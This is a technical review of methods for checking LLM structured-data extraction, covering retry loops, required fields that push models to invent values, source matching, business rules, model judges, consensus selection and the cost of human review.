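*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) tested how much the wording of the error message matters. Two small open-weight models played 50 text games in which they planned up to four commands, such as "go east" and "take spork". If the plan contained a command that the game didn't allow, the model received an error message and could try again, with at most four calls in total.

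| Content of the error message | Games solved by Qwen 14B | Games solved by Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| The number of the failed command | 14 | 8 |
| Its location and text, as labelled fields | 18 | 9 |
| Location, text and up to 12 allowed commands, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| Location, text and up to 12 allowed commands, as labelled fields | 36 | 29 |

Nearly all the gain came from listing the allowed commands, and labelled fields were no better than prose. On a subset of 15 games, Qwen solved four with the basic message, whether it had four calls or eight. With the full message, it solved 11 with four calls and 12 with eight. Extra attempts are therefore of little use without new information.

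For an invoice, this suggests that a message rejecting the currency "US$" should list the permitted codes. But unlike a game, which is won only if the plan works, a schema check accepts any permitted value, even a wrong one. If an invoice doesn't mention payment and the model is told that the status must be "paid" or "unpaid", it can pass the check by choosing either, though the invoice supports neither.

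Showing the model its error doesn't always help. *Failing to Explore* (2026), which tested models on interactive search tasks, reports that repeating a request without mentioning the error worked better than explaining it, because models often persisted with an invalid query even after the explanation. It gives no figures for this comparison. The errors were rare and the reply format was already enforced, so a fresh attempt may have been enough, but a model that always exceeds a length limit needs to be told the limit.

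### Retrying compared with constrained decoding

In *Good-Enough Structured Generation* (2025), Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, who later wrote *The Format Tax*, compared retrying against the providers' structured-output modes on 9,558 real JSON schemas. They measured coverage, the share of schemas for which the model produced a valid record, and allowed up to five retries.

| Model and method | Coverage on first attempt | Final coverage | Average time |
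|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, structured-output mode | 50.2% | 50.2% | 1.7 s |
| GPT-5 nano, retry from scratch | 86% | 94% | 4.1 s |
| GPT-5 nano, retry with the errors | 86% | 94% | 3.6 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, structured-output mode | 77.9% | 77.9% | 1.9 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, retry from scratch | 91% | 97% | 3.2 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, retry with the errors | 91% | 98% | 3.1 s |

Most of the advantage came before any retry. For GPT-5 nano, 36 of the 44 points came from dropping the structured-output mode, which often couldn't handle the schema, and retries added the other eight. Including the errors made little difference on ordinary schemas but raised GPT-5 nano's coverage from 86.6% to 92.1% on the most complex group.

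These results are good evidence that retrying can handle a much wider range of schemas. They matter less to a company with one schema, because it can often rewrite that schema to use only rules its provider supports. It can also use constrained decoding for the basic structure and check the remaining rules with code. Coverage counts any valid record, even if its values are false.

### Six Python implementations

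Shapiro and colleagues measured validity and correctness separately on five business tasks. They ran 300 synthetic items three times each through six Python implementations, for 5,400 runs, all with GPT-4o-mini. The plain SDK implementation called OpenAI directly with schema mode on, then checked the reply with Pydantic. The other five used libraries for building language-model applications.

Among the outputs that satisfied the schema, many fell below the study's quality threshold of 0.99 out of 1:

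| Task | Valid outputs | Below the threshold | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering policy questions | 609 | 370 | 61% |
| Extracting records | 1,194 | 642 | 54% |
| Routing support requests | 551 | 175 | 32% |
| Writing SQL queries | 600 | 94 | 16% |
| Summarizing reports | 737 | 9 | 1% |

The threshold is strict enough that one wrong field can put a record below it. PydanticAI's average extraction score was 0.921, which suggests that most of its fields were right. No person had reviewed the low-scoring outputs, and the 1,194 extraction outputs came from only 100 documents. Still, a company that accepted every valid record would have stored many with at least one apparent error.

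The study also found a very large gap between the implementations. The table shows the share of outputs that satisfied the schema.

| Implementation | Extraction | SQL | Summaries | Policy questions | Routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PydanticAI | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LangGraph | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DSPy | 99.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Plain SDK | 33.3% | 33.3% | 64.0% | 35.3% | 33.3% |
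| Agno | 33.3% | 33.3% | 63.3% | 35.3% | 34.0% |
| CrewAI | 32.0% | 33.3% | 64.0% | 35.3% | 0% |

Shapiro and colleagues take this as evidence that the way a program connects a model to its schema matters a great deal, though they don't credit any particular library feature. Even that reading is doubtful, because several details suggest a fault in the run itself:

- A rate of 33.3% is what would result if one of the three runs for each item worked and the other two failed.
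- The three weak implementations failed almost equally often on the same tasks. Their valid summaries numbered 96, 95 and 96 out of 150, and each had 53 valid policy answers.
- If invalid outputs scored zero, as CrewAI's routing results suggest, the plain SDK's valid extraction records averaged about 0.92, the same as PydanticAI's.
- In a separate test of 25 items, every output from the plain SDK was valid on the first call.

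An outage or a rate limit could have produced this pattern, since the study counted failed calls in its totals. But the cause is unknown, because the paper does not explain the 33.3% scores and its public code leaves out the result files by default. The gap is therefore poor evidence for choosing PydanticAI over direct calls. CrewAI's complete failure on routing may be a separate problem, because the plain SDK and Agno did not share it.

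### Errors that never trigger a retry

A retry can fix only the faults that a check detects. If no check catches an invented due date, for example, the output passes on the first attempt.

In a small programming experiment by Ray and Goyal, Qwen wrote solutions to 15 problems, and a retry loop checked each one against a single visible test. All 15 passed, so the loop never retried, but one solution failed the full set of hidden tests. Better error messages could not have helped, because the visible test never produced an error.

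Extra checks help only if they catch the mistakes the model makes. Shapiro and colleagues switched on extra domain checks in PydanticAI and ran 45 trials per task. Average quality rose from 0.966 to 0.973 on policy questions and from 0.920 to 0.933 on routing, and stayed at 0.867 on SQL. The model always made exactly one call per item, so the checks never caused a retry and repairs can't explain the gains. Variation between runs is a more likely cause.

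The paper's example check for SQL rejects queries that could change the database or that don't fit its tables, but the query that counted revenue twice would pass both tests. Catching that mistake requires checking the result, such as by comparing it with a known total.

### Required fields as a cause of invention

Strict validation can also cause a model to produce false values. Usman tested this directly by comparing response formats. GPT-5.5 almost never invented reactions to social media posts when it answered in prose, but always did when the format required fields for them.

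Usman also used constrained decoding to force five open-weight models to follow the schema. When every field required an answer, the models invented content in 98–100% of trials. Permitting "insufficient evidence" or null didn't help. In 203 trials, apparently pooled across the models tested, the models never chose either for the mood, the themes or the quotation. They did so 12 times for the level of controversy, but still filled in the other fields.

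Telling models not to guess was also unreliable. When models answered in prose, an instruction not to infer a mood cut the rate of invented moods from 39% to 4%. With required fields, the same instruction made no difference for four of six models, including GPT-5.5, although Phi-4 stopped inventing moods completely. Usman ran this part only ten times per model.

*Padding to k* (Barali and Paudel, 2026) tested a similar rule, a minimum number of items in a list, on 558 real documents. In one example, an email contained a single request, but the schema required at least three. Qwen3.5-9B returned the request, another sentence from the email, and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan". The table gives the share of lists with more items than the document contained, averaged over eight open-weight models.

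| Rule for the list | Document has too few items (minimum 3 or 5) | Document has none (minimum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 34.5% | 34.9% |
| Minimum shown in the prompt | 55.4% | 42.3% |
| Minimum shown, with a line allowing fewer | 31.0% | 31.8% |
| Minimum enforced by constrained decoding | 90.1% | 82.4% |
| Minimum enforced, but "N/A" permitted | 51.0% | 30.0% |

The last column is closest to an ordinary required field, since the schema requires one item and the document has none. Permitting "N/A" brought these errors below the level with no minimum, which was better than Usman's open-weight models did. In the other column, half the lists were still too long. The line allowing fewer items also led models to omit more real items when the minimum was 3 or 5. They left out 24.3%, compared with 17.0% when there was no minimum.

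Barali and Paudel then tested the retry by sending back the bare validation error once whenever a model returned a list shorter than the minimum. Before the retry, 10.0% of these replies from Qwen3.5-9B had too many items, and after it 69.0% did. Kimi K3's share went up from 14.0% to 78.3%. Many of the rejected lists had been accurate, and the retry made them wrong.

That result is partly expected, because the error message repeated the minimum. The test was exploratory and covered only four open-weight models, so closed models may behave differently. It also covered only lists of text, not dates or amounts. Still, it is direct evidence that a standard retry can turn a correct answer into a false one. For Qwen3.5-9B, the share of overlong lists when the minimum was shown rose from 43–47% to 81–83% when the model reasoned before answering. In most of these cases, the model had written that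 there were too few items.

A retry loop could also push a model to invent an answer after it has declined to do so. When Usman asked Claude Opus 4.8 about a customer call with no transcript, it returned readable JSON with the status "insufficient_data" instead of the required fields. An ordinary validator would reject that reply and trigger a retry. Usman did not test the effect of a retry here, but the list experiment suggests that some models would then invent values for the required fields.

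Filler values don't solve the problem either. The *SO-Bench* prompt prescribes `#` for missing text, but if a field's pattern forbids that character, the model must use characters such as "A" or "0" to build the shortest value that fits the pattern. An invoice number invented this way passes validation, and later software may treat it as real.

A company can reduce the risk by allowing null wherever a document may lack the value, and by removing minimum lengths from lists whose size depends on the document. It can also add a line to the error message explaining that null is acceptable if the source gives no value. Barali and Paudel did not test a retry message with such a line, so a company should try it on documents known to lack the value. If a field can't be empty, the program can accept "insufficient data" and send the document to a person instead of retrying.

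## Checking values against the source, business rules and repeated answers

A value can fit the schema and still be wrong, so a company has to test the values themselves. It can do this in four ways, each of which misses different errors.

| Check | Input | Output | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source match | The record and the document's text | The place where each value occurs, or a similarity score | A real value in the wrong field |
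| Business rules | The record, sometimes with other company data | Pass or fail for each rule | Wrong values that are consistent with each other |
| Model judge | The record, the document and a question | A verdict, often with a probability | Errors that the judge also makes |
| Repeated answers | Several records extracted from one document | The most central record, or none | Errors that most of the answers share |

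### Matching a value to the source

For a source match, ordinary code searches the document's text for each extracted value. The code first has to put both into the same format, because the invoice shows `1,440.00` while the record may hold `1440.0`. Names and references need more steps. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which covers extracting citations from court judgments, tries three tests in turn. The first ignores capitals, spaces and punctuation, the second compares standard identifiers, and the third compares only the number and year of the cited document.

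If the code finds no exact match, it can accept a near match. This suits long passages with scanning errors but is dangerous for amounts. The wrong total `1,400.00` shares seven of its eight characters, in order, with `1,440.00`. A common similarity measure therefore scores the pair at 14/16, or 87.5%, and a threshold of 80% would accept the wrong total.

The threshold also affects how many hallucinations a study reports. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) checked passages that Gemini 2.5 Pro had quoted as evidence. For the same quotations, excluding those from tables and figures, lowering the threshold from 80 to 70 reduced the measured hallucination rate from 1.44% to 0.63%.

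A label check tests whether the value is in the right place. HALO, the system in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, combines it with other signals. An amount earns 0.30 for an exact match, 0.40 for appearing beside the expected label, 0.15 for a valid format and 0.15 for a plausible size. These weights would give the following scores for the invoice total:

| Extracted total | Exact match | Label | Format and size | Score |
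|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,440.00 (correct) | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 1,200.00 (the net amount) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 1,400.00 (not on the page) | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The invented due date also fails, because neither the date nor a label for it is on the page. If the invoice gave 31 December as a delivery date, the search would find it, and only the label check could catch the error.

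Short values are especially hard to check against the source, since a quantity of 2 may match many places on a receipt. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (Gurram, 2026) divides the match score by the number of equally good matches, so a value found in eight places keeps an eighth of its score.

Gurram tested source matching on 13,859 values that Claude Sonnet 5 had extracted from the text of 800 receipts. The published figures imply that about 63% of values with a match in the source were correct, compared with 28% of those without one. Used alone, source matching would have missed about 44% of the wrong values and flagged about 22% of the correct ones. A human audit found that the automatic scoring was too harsh, so the true share of correct values was probably higher.

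Source matching also can't catch a `null` that the model returns wrongly, because there is no value to search for, although code could look for a label such as "Due date:" and flag an empty field if the label is present. The search uses the parsed text, so if the scanning software misreads a digit, the wrong figure will match.

### Business rules and master data

Business rules compare the values in a record with each other. Suppose the invoice is dated 1 December 2026 and the company requires net plus tax to equal the total, tax to be 20% of net, and the due date to be no earlier than the invoice date. The table shows the results for four faulty records.

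| Fault in the record | Sum rule | Tax-rate rule | Date rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total of 1,400.00 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Net of 1,100.00 and tax of 340.00 | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Net of 1,000.00, tax of 200.00 and total of 1,200.00 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Invented due date of 31 December 2026 | Passes | Passes | Passes |

In the second record, the amounts still add up to 1,440.00, but the tax is 30.9% of the net. In the third, all three amounts are wrong but are consistent with each other. A source match would catch that record, because 1,000.00 and 200.00 are not on the invoice.

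A failed sum shows that something is wrong but not which of the three values to change. Rules also need to allow for rounding. *Invoice Information Extraction* includes a separate rounding amount in its sum rule, while *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents* (Hemmer, Coustaty and colleagues, 2025) allows a difference of 0.5%. On this invoice, that tolerance would accept a total of 1,446.00.

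Hemmer and colleagues tested such rules on records of up to 53 fields extracted from receipts. They required every value to appear word for word in the scanned text, then applied arithmetic rules. A small Mistral model trained on one of their two receipt collections got 74 of every 100 records entirely correct. All 100 passed the source match. The arithmetic rules caught 12 of the 26 faulty records but also rejected three of the 74 correct ones.

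With an untrained model, Pixtral 12B, only 4.5% of the records that passed every check were entirely correct. One reason is that a rule applies only if all its fields have values, so a record can pass with fields missing. The software also calculates some missing totals from the line items, so those totals always match. Both models are small and date from 2024. A current model would make fewer errors, but the gaps in the rules would remain.

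Correct records can break the rules too. In the two collections, 3.5% and 4.5% of the human-checked records did so, because of confusion between commas and decimal points, unreadable figures, discounts that the rules did not cover, or mistakes on the receipt itself. If such a record is sent back to the model, the model could change a figure it had read correctly.

A company can also compare a record with its master data, the reference records it keeps on suppliers, customers and products. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends this for values such as client identifiers, which a model may invent. Approved definitions serve a similar purpose for database queries. For the invoice, code could look up the supplier's tax number and bank account. This would catch a supplier that doesn't exist, but it would also flag a genuine new one. If the model chose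 the wrong one of two existing suppliers, the check would miss the error unless another field, such as the order number, belonged to only one of them.

### A second model as judge

Some correct values are not printed in the document. If an invoice is dated 1 December and marked "payable within 30 days", a due date of 31 December is right, but a source match would flag it. A second model can judge such cases. It receives the invoice, the record and a question such as "Does the invoice support this due date?", then returns yes or no, often with a probability. For the example invoice, a good judge should reject the invented date, the total of 1,400.00 and the altered net and tax, but the judge is also a model and may be wrong.

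Much of the evidence on judges comes from *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a collection of nearly 18,000 answers from six models in which people marked every passage that the source did not support. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer judges on 2,675 of these answers, 943 of which contained a hallucination. Five of the judges are decision models, which choose from a fixed list of verdicts without writing any text. The sixth, GPT-6 Sol, is a general-purpose model.

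| Judge | Hallucinated answers missed | Supported answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 2% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6% | 29% |
| Jev | 21% | 14% |
| Perplexity Decider | 31% | 3% |
| d1 | 41% | 7% |
| clef | 60% | 3% |

GPT-6 Sol, Jev and Perplexity Decider have almost the same balanced accuracy (the average of their success rates on hallucinated and supported answers), at about 82.6%, but they would behave very differently in use. If 50 of 1,000 invoices had an invented due date, GPT-6 Sol would catch 47 of them at these rates and flag 274 good invoices, while Perplexity Decider would catch 34 and flag about 30 good ones. A company that pays millions on a wrong date might prefer GPT-6 Sol, but about six in seven of the flagged invoices its staff checked would be good.

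Judges have improved since 2024, when Niu and colleagues tested a GPT-4 Turbo prompt that missed 2% of hallucinated answers but, by their figures, flagged about 59% of supported ones. Training a model on the task helped as much as using a newer one. They trained a Llama 2 model on examples from the same collection, and it missed 19% of hallucinated answers and flagged about 13% of supported ones, very close to Jev's results two years later.

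The answers in the collection are from old models, and errors by better models may be harder to spot. Perplexity Decider's balanced accuracy was 85% on answers from Llama 2 models but only 54% on answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, where guessing would give 50%. It also found 96% of answers with three or more marked errors but 57% of those with one, and an invoice with one invented date is more like an answer with one error. GPT-6 Sol did much better, with a balanced accuracy of 80% on the GPT answers, and it found 91% of the answers with one error.

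A detector can also score worse when errors are rare, because false alarms then make up more of what it flags. *Grounding Probes* (2026) tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. Its F1 score was 0.76 overall but about 0.40 on answers from two models that hallucinated about 10% of the time. A company whose error rate differs from those in the test has to set its own threshold.

Some apparent false alarms are real errors that the labels missed. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), people reviewed 25 answers that a judge had flagged but the labels marked as clean. None was a false alarm, and 22 contained some other error. But those labels covered only one planted claim per answer, whereas the annotators of *RAGTruth* looked for every unsupported passage. Missed errors therefore probably explain much less of the 29% for GPT-6 Sol.

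A judge's confidence doesn't reliably separate its correct verdicts from its wrong ones. Across the five kinds of error that Liu and colleagues tested, GPT-6 Sol stated a confidence of at least 90% in 69% of the verdicts it got wrong. Confidence was more useful for deciding when to ask another judge. When they had Jev judge the 20% of answers on which Perplexity Decider was least confident, balanced accuracy rose from 82.7% to 84.6%, at about 1% of the cost of using GPT-6 Sol.

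### Keeping the most central answer

The fourth check generates several answers to the same question and keeps the one most like the others. Fang, Nawrocki and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucination in Enterprise AI Workflows via Hybrid Utility Minimum Bayes Risk*, describe a version called HUMBR that Meta uses to interpret regulations. Minimum Bayes risk is a rule from decision theory for choosing the answer with the smallest expected loss:

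ŷ = argmin over c of Σ P(y | x) × L(y, c)

Here x is the prompt, P(y | x) is the probability that y is a valid answer, and L(y, c) measures how far a candidate c is from y. Since nobody knows the true probabilities, HUMBR uses the generated answers as a sample. It replaces loss with a similarity score, U, and gives each of N candidates its average similarity to the rest:

Sᵢ = 1/(N − 1) × Σ U(cᵢ, cⱼ), summed over all j ≠ i

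U(cᵢ, cⱼ) = α × similarity of meaning + (1 − α) × word overlap

HUMBR compares the meaning of two answers by turning each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and comparing the directions of the two lists. It measures word overlap with ROUGE-L, which depends on the longest sequence of words that both answers contain in the same order. Meta set α to 0.65. The system returns the candidate with the highest score, but gives no answer if that score is below a threshold, which Meta set at 0.8.

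Suppose five runs on the invoice return `null` three times and two different due dates. If identical values score 1 and different values score 0, each `null` matches two of the other four answers and scores 0.5, while the dates score 0. The method selects `null`, but the answer would be withheld under Meta's threshold. An isolated error, such as one total of 1,400.00 among four of 1,440.00, also scores 0 and is not selected. But if all five runs return 31 December 2026, that date scores 1 and passes any threshold, even if it is wrong.

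The similarity measure suits prose better than records. "The total due is 1,400.00" and "The total due is 1,440.00" share four of five words, so their overlap is 0.8. If their similarity of meaning is 0.95, the combined score is 0.65 × 0.95 + 0.35 × 0.8, or about 0.90. Two answers that give different amounts would therefore count as agreeing. Comparing each field exactly is safer for records.

### The error bound behind HUMBR

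Fang and colleagues prove that the central answer tends to be the right one if correct answers resemble each other and hallucinations are scattered. They also estimate how often a hallucination will win anyway. With K models that each give M answers, they count a failure when the share of hallucinated answers reaches the threshold τ. Answers from one model are correlated, by an amount ρ, so they carry less information than their number suggests:

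effective sample size = KM/(1 + (M − 1)ρ)

P(failure) ≤ exp(−2 × effective sample size × (τ − μ)²)

Here μ is the average error rate. In their example, four models give four answers each, with μ = 0.1, τ = 0.7 and ρ = 0.5. They put the chance of failure at roughly 0.01%, close to the figure of about 0.02% from their full probability model. But the simpler bound above, which they offer for planning, gives an effective sample size of 6.4 and a failure rate of up to 1%. Even with unlimited answers from the four models, the effective size could not exceed 8, and the bound would still be 0.3%.

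The calculation also assumes that the models make errors independently. If all four always made the same mistakes, they would behave like one model, and the same calculation would give a failure rate of about 6.4%, more than 300 times higher. Real systems fall somewhere in between. The calculation treats τ as a share of the answers, but HUMBR applies it to average similarity, which can be high even when two answers contradict each other.

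### HUMBR's results on public and company tasks

For the public tests, Fang and colleagues took eight answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash and switched off the threshold so that every question got an answer. They compared HUMBR with a single answer at temperature zero, with a model that picks the most consistent answer itself, and with the best possible choice if the correct answer were known.

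| Method | TruthfulQA: true and informative | LegalBench: classifying clauses | LegalBench: applying rules (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 69.5% | 34.0% | 42.9% |
| Model picks the most consistent | 76.5% | 36.5% | 45.5% |
| HUMBR | 80.3% | 50.2% | 50.8% |
| Best possible choice | 81.5% | 67.1% | 53.9% |

TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions, and LegalBench tests legal reasoning. HUMBR did better than the alternatives on all three measures, and it came close to the best possible choice on TruthfulQA. It still misclassified half the contract clauses, partly because none of the eight answers was right for about a third of the clauses.

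At Meta, HUMBR draws 16 answers from four models to explain what a regulation requires. Legal experts compared its drafts with drafts by lawyers working without AI, and preferred HUMBR's in 30 of 37 cases. The comparison included only cases on which both experts fully agreed, which may have excluded the cases that were hardest to judge. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the win rate runs from about 66% to 91%.

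| Reviewers' finding | Lawyers | HUMBR |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | 28.0% | 44.5% |
| Missing key sections | 28.0% | 0.8% |
| Contradicts the source | 4.7% | 2.5% |
| Uncited references | 12.4% | 25.2% |

The largest gain partly reflects the test's design. Lawyers defined each term once for the whole document, but the reviewers saw isolated passages and counted the definitions as missing. Uncited references doubled. Many were numbers the model had calculated from the regulation, which the paper describes as technically a form of hallucination. The company test therefore shows that experts liked the drafts, but it is weak evidence that HUMBR reduced hallucination, especially because it included no single-model comparison.

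### When the answers share an error

Choosing the central answer relies on the assumption that errors are scattered. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested this with 50 answers to each question from several models. On hard science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Its majority answer was wrong in 52% of all cases, so high agreement barely indicated accuracy. Agreement was more informative for GPT-4.1 mini when it reasoned step by step, as its majority answer was wrong in 28% of high-agreement cases and 42% of all cases.

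Comparing answers from different models is less useful when the models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. The overlap was larger between more accurate models, even those from different companies. A model used to judge another model's answers will accept errors they share, and the study found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, particularly those from the same company.

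A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

These tests used exam questions, and extraction has its own sources of shared error. Every model may receive the same misread scan, overlook the same note about a restated table, or have to fill a required field with no way to report missing information. Collecting more answers won't reveal these errors, but a check that uses different information might. If the scanning software misreads the total as 1,410.00, every model may copy that figure, but it will still fail the sum rule.

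### How much a second check adds

Suppose two checks each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, an error gets past both with probability 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If the misses are correlated, with m for the miss rate and r for the correlation, the probability is

P(both miss) = m² + r × m(1 − m)

| Correlation r | Errors that pass both | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 92% |
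| 0.5 | 12% | 88% |
| 1 | 20% | 80% |

With a correlation of 0.5, three times as many errors get through as with independent checks. The number of false alarms also depends on how often the checks flag the same records. If each check flags 10% of good records and either flag triggers a review, staff review 19% of good records when the flags are independent and 14.5% when their correlation is 0.5.

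In the study by Liu and colleagues, the judges Perplexity Decider and GPT-6 Sol were both wrong on the same 4% of answers, although they tended to make opposite kinds of mistake. If their errors had been independent within the hallucinated answers and within the supported answers, they would both have been wrong on only about 1.3%.

An average miss rate can also hide an error that one of the checks never catches. The sum rule catches many wrong totals but no invented due dates, so it adds nothing to a source match for due dates. A company should therefore choose which checks to combine for each field, for example pairing a source match with the sum rule for the total and with a judge for the due date.

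### The evidence for "zero hallucination"

HALO goes further and combines six layers:

1. The model answers from approved documents that the software retrieves.
2. The workflow follows fixed steps, with limits on model and tool calls.
3. A judge, source matching and business rules check the output.
4. If the evidence is too weak, the system declines to answer or passes the case to a person.
5. The software logs every search, tool call and model output.
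6. Monitoring looks for falling quality and tests possible fixes.

The paper, from the software company FlowX.AI, argues that the share of errors reaching users can be found by multiplying together the share that each layer misses. This holds only if the misses are independent. It also doesn't apply to layers such as logging, which can help explain an error afterwards but doesn't stop it.

The main example, an insurer whose hallucination rate falls from 28% to 8%, is hypothetical. The actual measurements use a small program separate from the company's product and cover only two of the six layers. The program scored 2,700 answers from *RAGTruth*. The table shows how well each check ranked hallucinated answers as riskier than clean ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

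| Check | Score |
|---|---|
| Source matching and arithmetic | 0.640 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 0.846 |
| GPT-5.4 mini as judge | 0.843 |
| Matching averaged with the Claude judge | 0.841 |
| Matching averaged with the GPT judge | 0.837 |

Adding the matching score to either judge made the ranking slightly worse. Matching alone flagged 84% of hallucinated answers, but the published figures imply that it also flagged 64% of clean answers, and 71% of answers overall.

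The paper describes matching as strong on one task, in which models wrote descriptions of businesses from structured records. Matching had an F1 score of 0.776 there, but 64.3% of the answers contained a hallucination, so flagging every answer would have scored 0.783. Matching wrongly flagged about 91% of the clean answers. It did rank the answers somewhat better than chance, and using one threshold for all the tasks may have hurt its results. This task is also the reverse of extraction, since the source is a record and the output is prose, so matching may do better on invoices.

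When the program withheld the half of the answers with the weakest support, 76.0% of the rest were free of hallucination, up from 65.1% with nothing withheld. Almost one in four still contained a hallucination, which is the clearest evidence against the paper's title. The paper acknowledges that some errors will always get through and presents "zero hallucination" as a commitment that the whole system enforces. It doesn't measure how many errors would get through all six layers.

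It suggests combining the signals differently, for instance by withholding an answer if either the judge or the source match flags it. At the threshold tested, that rule would withhold at least 64% of the clean answers, so a company would need a much less sensitive setting for the source match.

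## Human review and experience in company deployments

Automatic checks can flag an invoice, but the company still has to decide which invoices a person should look at. Reviewing every invoice removes most of the saving, while reviewing none lets the remaining errors go straight to the payments program. Companies usually compromise by giving each record a confidence score, accepting records above a threshold and sending the rest to staff.

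### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose an error on an invoice costs the company 200 and a review costs 2. Let p be the probability that the record is correct. Accepting it without review has an expected cost of 200(1 − p). If reviewers catch every error, a review costs 2 whatever the record contains, so accepting is cheaper when

200(1 − p) < 2

This means p > 0.99, so the company should accept a record automatically only if it is more than 99% likely to be correct.

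If reviewers catch only 80% of errors, a review costs 2 plus the expected cost of the errors they miss, 0.2 × 200(1 − p). Accepting is then cheaper when

200(1 − p) < 2 + 40(1 − p)

or p > 0.9875. The threshold falls slightly because a less effective review is worth less. In general, if an error costs E, a review costs R and reviewers catch a share c of errors, the company should accept a record when

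p > 1 − R/(c × E)

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces rules of this kind to Chow, who in 1970 worked out how to balance the penalty for an error against the penalty for declining to decide.

Reviewers can also turn correct records into wrong ones. If they catch 80% of errors but spoil 0.5% of correct records, the threshold drops further, to about 98.1%.

Errors that reviewers miss barely change the review threshold, but they can greatly increase the total cost. Suppose a company accepts 900 invoices without review, three of which are wrong, and reviews another 100, of which 20 are wrong. If each uncaught error costs 200 and each review costs 2, the total with perfect reviewers is 800. Reviewers who catch 80% of the errors miss four, one more than the number in the 900 unreviewed invoices, and the total doubles to 1,600.

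The cost of a review depends on how much the person has to check. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026), from Cleanlab, a company that sells such scores, describes scores for the whole record and for each field, so a reviewer can go straight to the doubtful values. If checking a single due date costs 0.20 instead of 2, the threshold for that field rises to 99.9% with perfect reviewers, so many more dates are worth checking. Scoring each field suits a system that reads 19 fields perfectly but often gets the due date wrong.

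A record can fall short of an accuracy threshold that each of its fields meets. If errors are independent, each field in a 20-field record must be about 99.95% likely to be correct for the whole record to be 99% likely to be correct.

### What a confidence score has to get right

The cost rule works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning about 99% of the values with a score of 99% are correct. Suppose a model gives 1,000 values a score of 99.5% each, but only 950 are correct. If each error costs 200, accepting all the values costs 10,000. Having perfect reviewers check them all, at 2 per value, would cost 2,000.

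A common measure of this problem is expected calibration error. It sorts values into bands by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − average confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of values in band b and N is the total. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) reports that open-weight models had an average confidence of 74–97%, but their error rates ranged from 3% on JSON extraction to 80% on one set of factual questions. The calibration error ranged from 0.05 to 0.61 and tended to be worst where the models made the most errors.

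A score also has to rank correct values above wrong ones. In *Beyond Logprobs*, Kumar (2026) showed with GPT-4o on real invoices that ranking and calibration can differ a great deal. Kumar, who works for the software company Perfios, had the model read each invoice twice. One prompt asked for each field in turn, which can push the model to fill a blank, and the other asked for whatever values stood out on the page. A separate classifier combined 40 signals, including whether the two readings agreed and how clearly the scanning software had read the text.

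| Confidence score | Ranking (0.5 is chance) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The model's stated confidence | 0.692 | 0.163 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.744 | 0.075 |
| Combined signals | 0.928 | 0.199 |
| Combined signals, recalibrated | 0.926 | 0.034 |

The combined score ranked values best but had the worst calibration of the four. Recalibration fixes this by adjusting scores to match the accuracy observed on documents with known answers. For example, if values that score 0.95 are right 80% of the time, recalibration changes their score to 0.80.

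The classifier also has to be calibrated for the company's own documents. When Kumar applied it to receipts, which it had not been trained on, its ranking score fell to 0.858 and its calibration error was 0.237. Recalibrating on receipts reduced the error to 0.025.

### How many values can skip review

Even a perfect ranking can't make up for a model that is often wrong. Let μ be the share of all values that are wrong and α the highest error rate the company will tolerate among accepted values. Suppose it accepts a share s. The accepted part can contain at most αs errors. The reviewed part can contain at most 1 − s, which happens when every value in it is wrong. So μ ≤ αs + (1 − s), and the share that must go to review is at least

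(μ − α)/(1 − α)

Kotte uses this formula as a first test of whether an automation target is feasible. If 5% of values are wrong and the company wants at most 1% wrong among those it accepts without review, at least 4% must go to review. The actual share will be higher because no real score perfectly ranks wrong values apart from correct ones.

The formula also shows that Kumar's headline result is mistaken. The paper reports 99.1% accuracy when the system accepts 80% of values and sends the other 20% to people. But only 73.3% of the test values were correct. Even if the system accepted all of them, accuracy among the accepted values could not exceed 73.3/80, or about 92%. To reach 99.1%, the system would have to send at least 26% of values to review. The 99.1% may describe a smaller group of high-confidence values, since the abstract attributes it to the "top confidence band". The test set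 also had only 267 fields, too few to support a claim of 99% accuracy with much certainty.

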